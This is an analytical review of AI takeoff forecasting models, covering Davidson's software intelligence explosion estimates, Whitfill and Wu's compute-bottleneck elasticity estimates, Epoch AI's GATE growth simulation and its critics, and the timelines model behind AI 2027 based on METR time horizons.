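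| Progress compressed into one year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 13 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Ten years | 420 | 21 | 4.8 |

Three years of progress can happen in one year even if r is below 1, as long as automation speeds research up enough at the start. For ten years of progress to happen in one, r almost has to be at least 1, and software must also have ten orders of magnitude left to gain. Davidson thought it "quite plausible" that r was already below 1, and he saw a good chance that it would fall below 1 along the way even if it started higher.

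### The word "exactly"

Davidson had presented *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* as an evaluation of "exactly how dramatic the software intelligence explosion will be". In the comments, a critic worried that readers would mistake the formality of the paper's estimates for evidence. The critic thought crude estimates were useful if their authors stressed how crude they were, but expected that few people interested in takeoff would spend hours reading the paper. The rest would assume that a forecast of the explosion's size contained evidence about its size. The critic had found no evidence about the limits of software, which determine when the explosion stops.

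Davidson removed the word and said he had meant to contrast the paper with the earlier one, which left the size out. He also said that an earlier draft had more caveats, that reviewers found them excessive, and that he now thought he should have ignored the reviewers. The published summary still called the model "extremely basic" and included the phrase "garbage in, garbage out". After the exchange he added a notice that guesswork and subjective judgment strongly influence the results, and warnings about the estimate of the limits.

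But he rejected the claim that he had no evidence about size. If r is below 1, he said, the explosion can't last long, so evidence about r is also evidence about size. He also called ten orders of magnitude a demanding figure, since it is more than the total efficiency gain in many technologies and about as much as computing hardware has ever achieved. He conceded that the guesses he had collected from experts were "particularly untrustworthy", but argued that they still carried some signal, since it had been possible that the experts would name no large improvement beyond the brain.

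Another commenter thought that a calculation can be no more accurate than its worst input, just as there is no point in calculating a square's area to ten digits if you know its side only to within 10%. Davidson replied that he had rounded his results to one digit and that, without the simulation, he would have had a worse idea of what his guesses implied.

The complaint about the word "exactly" and Davidson's defense of the calculation are both fair. Working out what a set of guesses implies doesn't make the guesses more precise, but it can show that someone's beliefs are inconsistent. The objection about limits matters much more for the 20% figure than for the chance of compressing three years of progress. If software can still improve a thousandfold, its limits barely affect that chance, which depends mostly on r and the initial speed-up. The 20% figure requires ten million times more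 room than a thousandfold improvement, and the evidence for so much room was mostly the experts' guesses.

### Can cheap labor make up for scarce chips?

In the toy model, adding a ceiling on experiments mattered more than the value of r. The compute bottleneck objection is that such a ceiling may exist in reality. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the stock of chips stays fixed, the researchers may have to wait for their experiments to run.

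Eth and Davidson considered whether progress could be slowed by limited computing power for experiments and by the months it takes to train a new model from scratch. They argue in their summary that better algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. As AI improves its software, each experiment would therefore need less computing, and the same chips could run more of them.

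Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question by using company data to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labor and research computing power. When labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing, a company that minimizes its costs uses about σ% more computing per researcher. σ corresponds to Davidson's substitution parameter through ρ = 1 − 1/σ. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plentiful labor can make up for scarce chips. They are complements if σ is below 1, in which case the scarce input holds research back.

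Suppose that companies spend half their research budget on computing at the start, and AI then makes labor vastly more plentiful while the chips stay the same. Whitfill and Wu's equations then give these gains in effective research effort:

| σ | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330 times | No ceiling |
| 1 | 32 times | No ceiling |
| 0.89 | 16 times | 325 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
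| 0 | No gain | No gain |

The value of r needed for an explosion therefore depends on σ. If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labor's share of spending, which is 2 if labor and computing each take half. If σ is below 1, no value of r is enough in the long run unless β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. In that case even a fixed number of human researchers would make ever faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

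They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared the ratio of research computing to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of computing. This gave σ = 2.58, so labor and computing looked like strong substitutes. They then tried a second equation in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, so each researcher needs more computing power as models grow. This gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

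Both equations use the same history, in which computing became much cheaper relative to wages and the companies bought far more of it per employee. If computing is a general resource that researchers can use in varying amounts, this looks like the companies substituting computing for researchers. If researchers need experiments that match the scale of the latest models, the companies bought the extra computing to keep up, and their purchases don't show that it can replace people.

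Statistical error can't explain the disagreement, because the standard errors, about 0.66 for the first estimate and 0.42 for the second, are small compared with the gap. More data of the same kind would not help much. The uncertainty about this single parameter is structural, and choosing between the equations requires knowing how researchers learn from small experiments. If small experiments reliably predict what happens in large models, and researchers get better at learning from them as models grow, the first equation is closer to the truth.

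Whether Eth and Davidson's reply works depends on the same question. Better algorithms let a company repeat last year's experiment with fewer chips, but they also make the largest training run more powerful on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu note that if every useful experiment has to be about as big as that run, the two effects cancel and the number of useful experiments does not rise.

Whitfill and Wu considered the evidence inconclusive. The first equation relies on better data, but if it were right, adding the size of the largest training runs should not have changed the answer. The second has a more serious data problem, because the companies don't publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. The number of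 frontier-sized experiments in their data is therefore constant by assumption. They admit that this could make the second estimate "badly wrong".

The ratio is disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The two sources may draw the line between research and training differently, but as stated, their ratios differ by a factor of 27. Using the wrong ratio does not affect the estimate of σ if the ratio is off by the same factor everywhere. It does if the ratio changed over time, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

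Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation in several ways and described the results as qualitatively similar each time. That holds for the second equation, but for the first, one check that changed how they calculated the price of computing moved the estimate of σ from above 1 to 0.89. The standard error was about 0.1, so the true value could be above or below 1. The sign of σ − 1 is less informative than it may seem, because even 0.89 would allow a great deal of acceleration before the ceiling mattered. As the table shows, a thousandfold increase in labor would still yield a 16-fold increase in effort.

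A shortage of chips could also limit progress by restricting training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others which found that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. In their extreme illustration, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A passes T, better algorithms achieve nothing until training compute increases. But they note that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because companies were building large models, and might find other kinds if the supply of chips stopped growing.

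### What the companies' own data suggest

Researchers can measure how much AI currently helps them without choosing a value of σ. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, do this by estimating how much one extra unit of AI capability raises research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

In Epoch's data, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. At r = 1, software keeps doubling at a constant pace only if research effort also doubles each time. Progress therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by about 15%, which doubles it over 4.5 points.

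They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 alongside the company's coding agent. Studies at that time had not established that AI made engineers faster at all. In a survey published in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, compounded, whereas 15% a point would have made them roughly ten times as productive.

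The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They also note that a gain in what staff can do raises total research effort by less, since labor is only part of the input. Both points strengthen the case against a current explosion. But the 15% threshold assumes r = 1. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate on their list, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to around 7%, so the reported 9% would exceed it. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which is 2% to 4% a point over the same 16 points and below both thresholds.

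The same paper also uses company spending to estimate the returns. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers by a measure of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. A 2023 study puts that measure at 0.15 to 0.3. To exceed the 15% threshold, companies would have to spend more than half their research budgets on running AI even at the higher value, and at the lower value no share would be enough. However, the 2023 figure is out of date, and no company publishes the share it spends on running AI.

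In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Without the starting share, it is unclear how large it became. It could have grown from 0.01% to 1%, or from 0.5% to 50%.

Most of the other recent evidence also comes from the companies. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. They also compared researchers' decisions in AI research with Claude's. Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. A randomized trial from 2025, which didn't depend on self-reports, found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The models in that trial are now old,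 so it mainly shows that people's own impressions need checking.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration but might soon. This cautious reading of weak data covers only the present, so it can't confirm or refute the Forethought forecast, which begins when AI can do all the research.

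Models have gained parameters faster than anyone can measure them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) separates two effects of better software, which lets the same chips do more AI work and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Each effect has its own elasticity, so a single value of r no longer describes the loop. The model deliberately leaves out the possibility that training or experiments run short of chips. It therefore gives the conditions under which AI labor can replace human labor, but leaves open whether σ would stop the explosion anyway.

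### Experiments that could measure the parameters

Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure σ. Cunningham and colleagues describe a trial in which managers at an AI company would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so they suggest using AI agents as the extra labor. The cheapest option is to survey managers about how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

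The three answers would indicate whether researchers and computing are substitutes or complements. The inputs are substitutes if the gain from extra researchers multiplied by the gain from extra computing is larger than the gain from doubling both, and complements if it is smaller. For example, a manager who answers 1.3, 1.4 and 1.9 has described complements, because 1.3 × 1.4 is 1.82, which is less than 1.9.

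Unfortunately, doubling is too small a change to distinguish the cases. If labor and computing matter equally and doubling both doubles progress, a team with extra labor alone would progress faster by these factors:

| Labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.5 |
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 100 times as much | 2 | 10 | 50 |

Managers can't distinguish a 1.33-fold speedup from a 1.5-fold one by guessing, and a trial would need many teams to detect the difference. With 100 times the labor, the difference would be obvious, and AI agents could make a trial of that size affordable. Reducing a team's computing power may be cheaper still. In these equations, a team with a tenth of the chips makes a tenth as much progress as a team with ten times the labor and all the chips, so σ can be estimated from either trial.

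Another trial could measure how much extra capability helps research by giving randomly chosen researchers a better model. If the two models were one point apart on Epoch's index, the effect would be hard to detect because it would be about 15%. If they were five points apart and AI progress were already sustaining itself, research output would differ by about a factor of two, which a modest trial could detect. The main difficulty is that the companies need a better measure of research output than lines of code or staff opinion.

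A short trial can't measure β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, because the effect shows only after software has improved many times over. Researchers could estimate it from several years of the records that Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish, including the training compute of models released since 2024. Until the companies release those records, outside researchers have to keep guessing the ratio of research compute to training compute from press reports.

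## GATE and its forecast of 23% growth in 2027

In March 2025 Epoch AI put estimates of this kind into GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a simulation of the whole world economy that anyone could run on a website. With the default inputs, world output grows by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, called that figure extremely unlikely to be correct, although both had worked on the model. They still thought they had learned something from GATE, because its general lessons could be right even if its numbers were wrong. Defenders of other takeoff models argue similarly, and GATE is a good test of the argument because two of its builders openly rejected its numbers.

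### From money to automated tasks

GATE starts in 2025 with world output of $110 trillion, and has three modules. The first turns money into effective compute. Spending can go toward chips and data centers, research on better chips, or research on better software. Better software improves every chip in use, while better hardware improves only the chips that companies buy afterwards. Buying quickly is expensive, because chip factories take about two years to build. Let x be the computing installed in a year as a multiple of the existing stock. With *GATE*'s default values, the cost, as a multiple of what the stock is worth, is

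((2x + 1)^4 − 1) / 8

Installing as much computing as already exists (x = 1) costs ten times the value of the existing stock, and installing twice as much costs 78 times that value.

The second module turns effective compute into automation. AI can do 10% of the tasks in the economy until effective compute reaches about 10^30.6 operations. Each further tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do every task at 10^36.5, a figure that Epoch's team took from Cotra's report on biological anchors. Companies can make up for a small training run by letting the AI compute for longer on each task, which by default can have the same effect as a training run up to about 300 times larger. Compute not used for training powers "digital workers", which take over automated tasks from people. One assumption is that AI can do physical tasks without robots.

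The third module is a standard economic growth model. Output depends on capital, such as buildings and machines, and on a combination of all tasks. The default substitution parameter between tasks, ρ, is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity σ of 0.61. At that value, the tasks AI can't do limit how much the other tasks can add to output, which economists call the Baumol effect.

Epoch's team had no direct measurement of ρ. They took a survey's range for the elasticity of substitution in whole economies, 0.45 to 0.87, converted both ends into values of ρ, and chose roughly the midpoint. (The exact midpoint is −0.69.) The survey's estimates concern how easily an economy replaces labor with capital, not how easily one task replaces another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out this origin, then uses the same elasticity, 0.61, as its baseline for tasks within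 AI research, with a range from 0 to 0.83.

As in Davidson's model, ρ limits how much partial automation can raise output. With a fixed stock of capital and GATE's default values, automating a share f of tasks can multiply output by at most 1/(1−f)^1.65 if people move to the remaining tasks, and by at most 1/(1−f) if they can't. Users can lower ρ as far as −5.

| Share of tasks AI can do | ρ = −0.65, workers move | ρ = −0.65, workers stay | ρ = −5, workers move |
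|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 3.1 times | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 70% | 7.3 times | 3.3 times | 2.6 times |
| 90% | 45 times | 10 times | 6 times |

With the default values, increasing the share of automated tasks from 10% to 30% raises the limit on output by 51%, or 23% a year over two years. The match with GATE's forecast is a coincidence, since the simulation follows its own path and never has unlimited digital workers. But the calculation shows that the equations ordinarily produce such growth if automation moves that fast.

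In GATE, an imaginary planner decides each year how to divide the world's output between consumption and investment, and how to divide compute between training AI and running it. These choices determine how fast automation proceeds. The planner tries to give a typical household the best possible consumption over the long run, discounting future well-being by 5% a year. It represents the entire world, faces no competitors and, unless the user changes a setting, knows exactly how much automation each amount of compute will bring. So it immediately invests in automation that will bring returns only years later.

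### The 2025 forecast and what happened

In the default run, the planner spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Potlogea and Ho put that at 24% of world output, while Epoch's launch post for *GATE*, three months earlier, put the share at 20%. The planner spends this much because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that can do every task would capture much of that value. Developing such AI even slightly sooner can therefore justify enormous spending, despite the steep cost of building quickly.

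Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, according to a 2026 Tom's Hardware article. GATE's investment figure for 2025 is about 60 times the four companies' total for that year. The companies' total includes warehouses and other projects unrelated to AI, while GATE's figure also covers chip factories, research on chips and software, and spending by every other firm in the world. But even if the additional spending were twice the four companies' total, GATE's figure would still be about 20 times the combined amount.

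Nobody can check the growth forecast until 2027 is over, but there was little sign that growth was approaching 23%. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.2% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026. The Fund's headline rate weights countries by purchasing power, whereas GATE starts from output in dollars at market prices. GATE also leaves out productivity gains that don't come from automation, so its 23% would be in addition to much of the growth the Fund normally measures. Neither difference matters much when GATE's forecast is about seven times the Fund's.

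Potlogea and Ho offered several reasons for the gap in investment. AI companies keep only part of the value they create. Investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes on their profits, may doubt that robots will arrive, or may avoid investments whose odds they can't estimate. Potlogea and Ho also said the model could be wrong in ways that investors can see. They couldn't identify the main cause, but still took the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

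That inference seems weak. If a model's recommended investment is 60 times actual investment, investors may be making a huge mistake, or the model may be wrong about what they gain from investing. The simulation can't show which explanation is right because it has no market, prices or competing firms. Epoch's team used real spending on computing to help choose the initial automated share of 10%, so the model starts near reality, but it departs from it as soon as the planner makes a decision.

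### Three add-ons and a desired result

Epoch's team expected the default run to be too aggressive, so they built three optional add-ons to slow it down. The R&D wedge makes the planner underestimate the return on research by a chosen factor, because a company's discoveries also benefit its rivals. The planner then commits to a plan and never corrects the mistake. Investor uncertainty makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. In the third, workers who lose a task to AI never take up another, so the remaining tasks gain no human labor.

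Potlogea and Ho set the wedge to 10 and had the planner assume a 50% chance that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together, these add-ons cut the initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion. The wedge alone barely changed the investment, so most of the cut came from uncertainty. With all three add-ons active, the economy grows by 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their peak. Explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year, still occurs around the point of full automation.

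Epoch's team had expected the add-ons to do more, and took the result as a sign that explosive growth is robust. But the add-ons don't remove its main cause, full automation. In the uncertainty add-on, the planner considers several possible automation curves, and all the wrong ones level off before 100%. The true curve always reaches 100%, even if the planner doubts it will, because the team wanted to study the transition to AI that can do everything. After full automation, scarce human labor no longer limits output, and the economy can grow about as fast as it can build chips and machines. Investors' doubts don't change that, so the add-ons mainly test how long explosive growth takes to arrive.

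Potlogea and Ho could have kept adding bottlenecks until the forecast looked sensible. They worried that this would amount to "forcing the model to produce a particular desired outcome", and left the add-ons off by default. Their worry is reasonable, because a modeler who believes that growth will stay near 3% can always add enough frictions to keep it there, and the simulation's result would then only reflect that belief.

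However, leaving out a known bottleneck is also a choice that affects the result. Nobody thinks that one planner controls the world's savings or that AI can repair a roof without a body. An add-on would be less arbitrary if its size came from evidence other than the forecast it is meant to correct. Economists could use past factory closures to estimate how slowly displaced workers change jobs, then put that figure in the model regardless of its effect on the growth forecast. The paper cites research on how workers adjust to such shocks, which typically finds large obstacles, but GATE only lets users assume that workers change jobs instantly or not at all.

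### The automation curve and the single elasticity

Soon after GATE was released, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, who host a podcast on AI, discussed it in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). Benzell had commented on the model while Epoch was building it. Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Benzell said the easiest way to get such growth would be to destroy much of the economy in 2026.

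Their main objection was to the link between compute and automation. They called the curve a sigmoid, or S-shape, and said the modelers had no particular reason to choose it. The paper's equation is actually a straight line on a logarithmic scale with a flat stretch at each end, but the objection applies just as well. The modelers say they chose the shape because it was easy to work with, and they admit they have only "weak evidence" about the FLOP gap, which in GATE is the range from the first new automation to the last.

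When Fradkin narrowed that range on the website from 55% to 40% of the distance between today's AI and full automation, the large jump in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. With the narrower range, new automation starts at about 10^32.2 operations instead of 10^30.6. He found it suspicious that a number about which "no one has a clue" had so much influence.

Benzell also looked for settings that would prevent a takeoff. He raised the requirement for full automation to 10^41 operations, the highest value the website accepts, and world growth still reached 10% a year by 2030. He thought even someone who expects a takeoff should want a model in which one might not happen.

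Epoch's definition of the gap is part of the explanation. Users enter the gap as a share of the distance between the largest training run and full automation, so a higher requirement also widens it. Raising the requirement from 10^36.5 to 10^41 multiplies the compute needed for full automation by about 30,000, but the compute needed to start new automation by only about 100. Davidson's model had a similar hidden link between its thresholds. In GATE, someone who thinks every new task will be hard to automate has to change both the requirement and the gap.

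Benzell's complaint about GATE's figure of 10% for the share of tasks AI can already do, which he couldn't trace, is less fair. The paper gives two sources for it, though neither measures what AI can do. The first is the share of world output that went to computing in the 2000s, about 0.1%, which implies 10% automation under GATE's equations. The second is an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that the mix of tasks in production shifted by about 10% between 1987 and 2017.

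His objection to ρ is more serious. GATE gives every pair of tasks the same elasticity of substitution, so a user has to choose one value that covers even tasks as different as trimming hedges and driving a bus. Most pairs may be fairly good substitutes, but Benzell argued that the few close complements hold an economy back. Suppose AI can't do 5% of tasks, and everything else strictly depends on them. Output could then rise at most 20-fold if every worker could move to those tasks, and not at all if nobody could. An average over all pairs would hardly reflect this limit, so Benzell advised users to choose values of ρ that make tasks strong complements.

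Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, objected that the model keeps ρ fixed over time. AI that does routine work makes experienced staff more valuable, but it might later supervise or replace them, so whether AI complements human labor depends on how capable it is. Golub thought this could change both the speed of automation and its economic effects, and called it one of the most important things to add. Otherwise he praised the model, especially for distinguishing hardware from software improvements, which he hadn't seen in earlier work. He recommended that Epoch submit the paper to an economics journal, and wrote that even disputed equations were valuable because they give economists "a starting point to argue about".

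### Wrong numbers and general lessons

In its guide to the website, Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional forecasts that follow from the model's assumptions, not as Epoch's own predictions. Epoch recommends the model for understanding the general dynamics of automation and calls its numbers much less reliable. It also warns that the program sometimes fails to find the planner's best choice, and suggests changing the inputs slightly to see whether a strange result persists.

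Potlogea and Ho concluded that large accelerations in growth happen more easily than they had thought, since growth in the model can exceed 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks. They also concluded that much higher investment in AI could be justified. The model supports these conclusions only if they don't rely on the parts of it that produced the wrong numbers.

GATE's conclusion about investment does depend on its numerical forecasts, because it comes from the planner's spending, which the model missed by a factor of 60. Changing "$25 trillion" to "much more" makes the conclusion qualitative, but it still rests on the same calculation. Golub added that it isn't obvious that companies underinvest in AI research, because they also ignore the risks they impose on everyone else.

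The lesson about growth is harder to judge because it depends on the speed of automation as well as on ρ, which limits how much output can rise at each level of automation. A 51% rise in that limit adds 23% a year if it takes two years, but only about 4% a year if it takes ten. So the claim that growth exceeds 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks is partly a claim about the speed of automation, which Epoch's guide tells readers not to trust.

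Automation would be fast even without the planner's extravagant spending. Suppose effective compute instead keeps growing about 10.7-fold a year, the rate John Crox calculated from Epoch's data. If we start from the largest training run at the beginning of 2025 and count the extra computing at the time of use, new automation would begin around the spring of 2027. Going from 10% to 30% of tasks would then take about 15 months, or less than three years with the widest gap and the highest requirement that the website accepts.

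The lesson about growth therefore depends on the slope of the automation curve, not on $25 trillion of investment. Every slope that users can choose is steep at the current pace of progress, which explains why Benzell and Fradkin couldn't find a setting without rapid growth. Events up to October 2026 hardly test the slope, because at current rates the default curve is still in its flat stretch.

Epoch's team placed the start of the slope at 10^30.5 because other studies expected AI to be able to automate a good deal of work within a decade, and ten years of ordinary growth in training compute would lead to about that figure. In the simulation, better software, longer computing per task and the planner's spending also contribute, so it seems to reach the threshold within two or three years.

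GATE still supports a conditional claim. If each tenfold increase in effective compute lets AI take over another 15% of the world's work, including physical work, and people can move to the remaining tasks, then growth will accelerate long before full automation. This is useful because many economists expected bottlenecks to prevent that acceleration. But the result depends on the form of the equations, which Golub questioned. He suspected that many of the qualitative predictions might be fragile if ρ changes over time or varies greatly across the economy. In that case, discarding the numerical forecasts and keeping only the qualitative predictions wouldn't solve the problem.

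Fradkin raised his probability of growth above 20% in 2027 only slightly. Benzell kept his at one in a thousand and felt that thinking through the scenario had, if anything, made it less plausible. He argued that even if AI that could do everything arrived the next day, physical jobs would still take years to automate. In his view, if about a quarter of work can be done remotely, growth above 20% would require AI to take over all of it almost at once.

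Benzell began 90% confident that such a model would help people plan for different scenarios, but ended by calling GATE a useful intellectual contribution that wasn't yet a practical tool. Fradkin thought it helped technologists and economists talk to each other because it states their assumptions more clearly. Benzell agreed, and drew a conclusion that Epoch's team hadn't. When reasonable-looking numbers combine to give an absurd forecast, he said, either people should prepare for an explosion or some of the numbers are silly. On this view, a forecast as hard to believe as 23% growth is informative because it shows that at least one input or equation is probably wrong, though not which one.

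### The complaint that GATE is too slow

Ryan Greenblatt, a critic from outside economics, wrote in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* that GATE made "fatal assumptions" about the most important questions in a takeoff. He asked how returns to software research fall as software nears its limits, how AI gets better at research as training grows, and whether AI could speed up the construction of chip factories or bypass them. As far as he could tell, GATE's treatment of these questions amounted to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. He had spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections.

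The paper does answer the first question. Progress in software slows as it approaches a ceiling, set by default on the website at 10,000 times 2025 efficiency. His criticism on the second seems right. Research in GATE depends on spending, with no separate input for AI researchers. Epoch's estimate of r, 1.25, applies to research labor. To apply it to spending, the team multiplied λ by 0.35, giving 0.14. Doubling the research budget therefore speeds up software progress by only about 10%, and doubling the speed of progress would take about 140 times the budget.

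In GATE, AI can help with AI research only by making the world richer, which gives the planner more to spend. Potlogea and Ho acknowledged that GATE can't produce a software intelligence explosion in the usual sense, because the whole economy would have to grow by more than 1,000% a year at the same time. Greenblatt found that even GATE's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than the takeoff he considered most likely, and he suspected that no setting would let him correct this.

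GATE could thus overestimate growth in the world economy and underestimate the pace of AI research. Potlogea and Ho took criticism from both directions as a reason to give the results some weight. They also pointed out that the model leaves out AI's effect on general technological progress, which would raise growth further. But errors in opposite directions don't have to cancel out. Leaving out the software feedback loop affects how quickly AI improves in the model, while leaving out robots affects how quickly businesses can use it. Both critics could be right, with AI research accelerating dramatically while world growth in 2027 stays close to 3%.

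### The precedent in climate economics

Epoch calls GATE an integrated assessment model, a term familiar from climate economics, where such models link the economy to the climate. The best known is DICE, by the economist William Nordhaus. Like GATE, it has a planner who chooses investment to maximize long-run well-being. Emissions warm the planet, and a formula called the damage function converts the warming into lost output. Governments have used such models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more ton of carbon dioxide.

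In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck argued that we can learn very little about climate policy from these models. He wrote that the discount rate was arbitrary but strongly affected the results, that modelers had invented their damage functions without support from theory or data, and that the models were no help in assessing the possibility of a catastrophe, which he thought mattered most. He considered their apparent precision misleading. He later wrote that a modeler with so much freedom could obtain almost any result, and he proposed asking experts directly about the likelihood of extreme outcomes.

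Neither of GATE's reviewers applied this critique to the model, nor did Benzell and Fradkin, but much of it applies. GATE's automation curve works like a damage function, since it converts a quantity that researchers can measure fairly well into the one they care about, and the modeler chooses its shape. Greenblatt's complaint about missing superhuman performance resembles Pindyck's about missing catastrophes. Potlogea and Ho's worry about a desired outcome is nearly the same as Pindyck's claim that a modeler can get any result.

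The point about discounting applies less well to GATE, because the benefits it models arrive much sooner than climate damage. A trillion dollars of climate damage a century from now is worth about $52 billion today at a discount rate of 3% and less than $8 billion at 5%. A trillion dollars of benefits ten years from now is worth $744 billion at 3%, the lowest rate GATE's users can choose, and $508 billion at 7%, the highest.

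Other economists defended the climate models. John Weyant argued that they help people work out what follows from a given set of assumptions, which is close to how Epoch defends GATE. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock accepted many of the criticisms but wanted to improve the models. A government weighing a regulation's costs and benefits needs some value for a ton of carbon, and without a model it would have to choose one less transparently. Their defense doesn't help GATE much, because no agency needs a forecast of world growth under full automation to make a routine decision.

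Climate economists also improved the weakest part of their models, the damage function, by estimating it from data on deaths, harvests and energy use in hot years instead of guessing it. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency used this newer research, along with a lower discount rate, to raise its estimate of the social cost of carbon from $51 a ton to $190. To estimate GATE's curve in a similar way, researchers would need repeated measurements of the share of work that AI can do as its effective compute grows, including physical work, which the model now treats like any other work.

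## The timelines model behind AI 2027

Nobody had measured the share of work that AI can do, but in March 2025, the month Epoch released GATE, METR published something similar for coding. It was a record, going back to 2019, of the length of coding tasks that AI models could complete. In April the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, used the record to support *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over its own development during 2027 and is superintelligent by the end of the year. In one of the story's two endings, AI kills everyone. Nearly a million people visited the website within weeks.

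Several research supplements accompanied the story. One forecasts when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", and another how soon superintelligence will follow. In June a computational physicist criticized the first in detail. A co-author conceded some of the points but defended publishing the model as the "least bad" one. The argument then widened to whether a flawed model is better than none.

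### METR's time horizon

METR gives the same tasks, mostly in software, to AI models and to skilled people. A task's length is the average time taken by the people who complete it. AI models fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to find its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is typically about a fifth as long. A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person an hour, and the AI usually finishes them much faster.

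METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. From 2024 it doubled every three and a half months, though only a few models support that figure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. In *Beyond The Last Horizon*, the AI Futures Project says it likes METR's graph and calls a straight line "a great place for a forecast to start".

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. The people who set the time for each task were competent but not always experts, and they didn't know the code they were working on. Oliver Habryka, who worked on *AI 2027*, pointed out that a different set of tasks, such as writing or graphic design, would produce a very different curve. A one-year horizon on METR's tasks therefore doesn't show that an AI could do a year-long project inside a company.

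### Two routes to a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do. The company must also be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 agents for every research engineer it employs, each completing tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

The first method, time horizon extension, starts from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and estimates when it will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland thought such a coder would need to handle real projects that take the best people about six months. Because METR's tasks are easier than real work, he translated this into ten years of working time (20,000 hours) on METR's scale, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half (about 240 hours). The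 forecasters took 4.5 months as the first doubling time, a compromise between METR's long-run and recent trends. They then added about four months for making the AI fast and cheap, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they release.

Later doublings follow one of three patterns. Each doubling takes as long as the one before in the exponential pattern, 10% less time in the superexponential pattern, and 10% more in the subexponential pattern. Lifland gave the exponential and superexponential patterns a probability of 45% each, and Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%.

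The result is a number of months at the 2024 pace of progress. The simulation then advances one day at a time, speeding up algorithmic research as the superhuman coder gets closer. By the end, AI makes that research 8.5 times as fast in Lifland's median estimate and 5.5 times as fast in Jurkovic's. The forecasters assumed that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power, which AI doesn't accelerate, so making algorithmic research 8.5 times as fast makes overall progress 4.75 times as fast.

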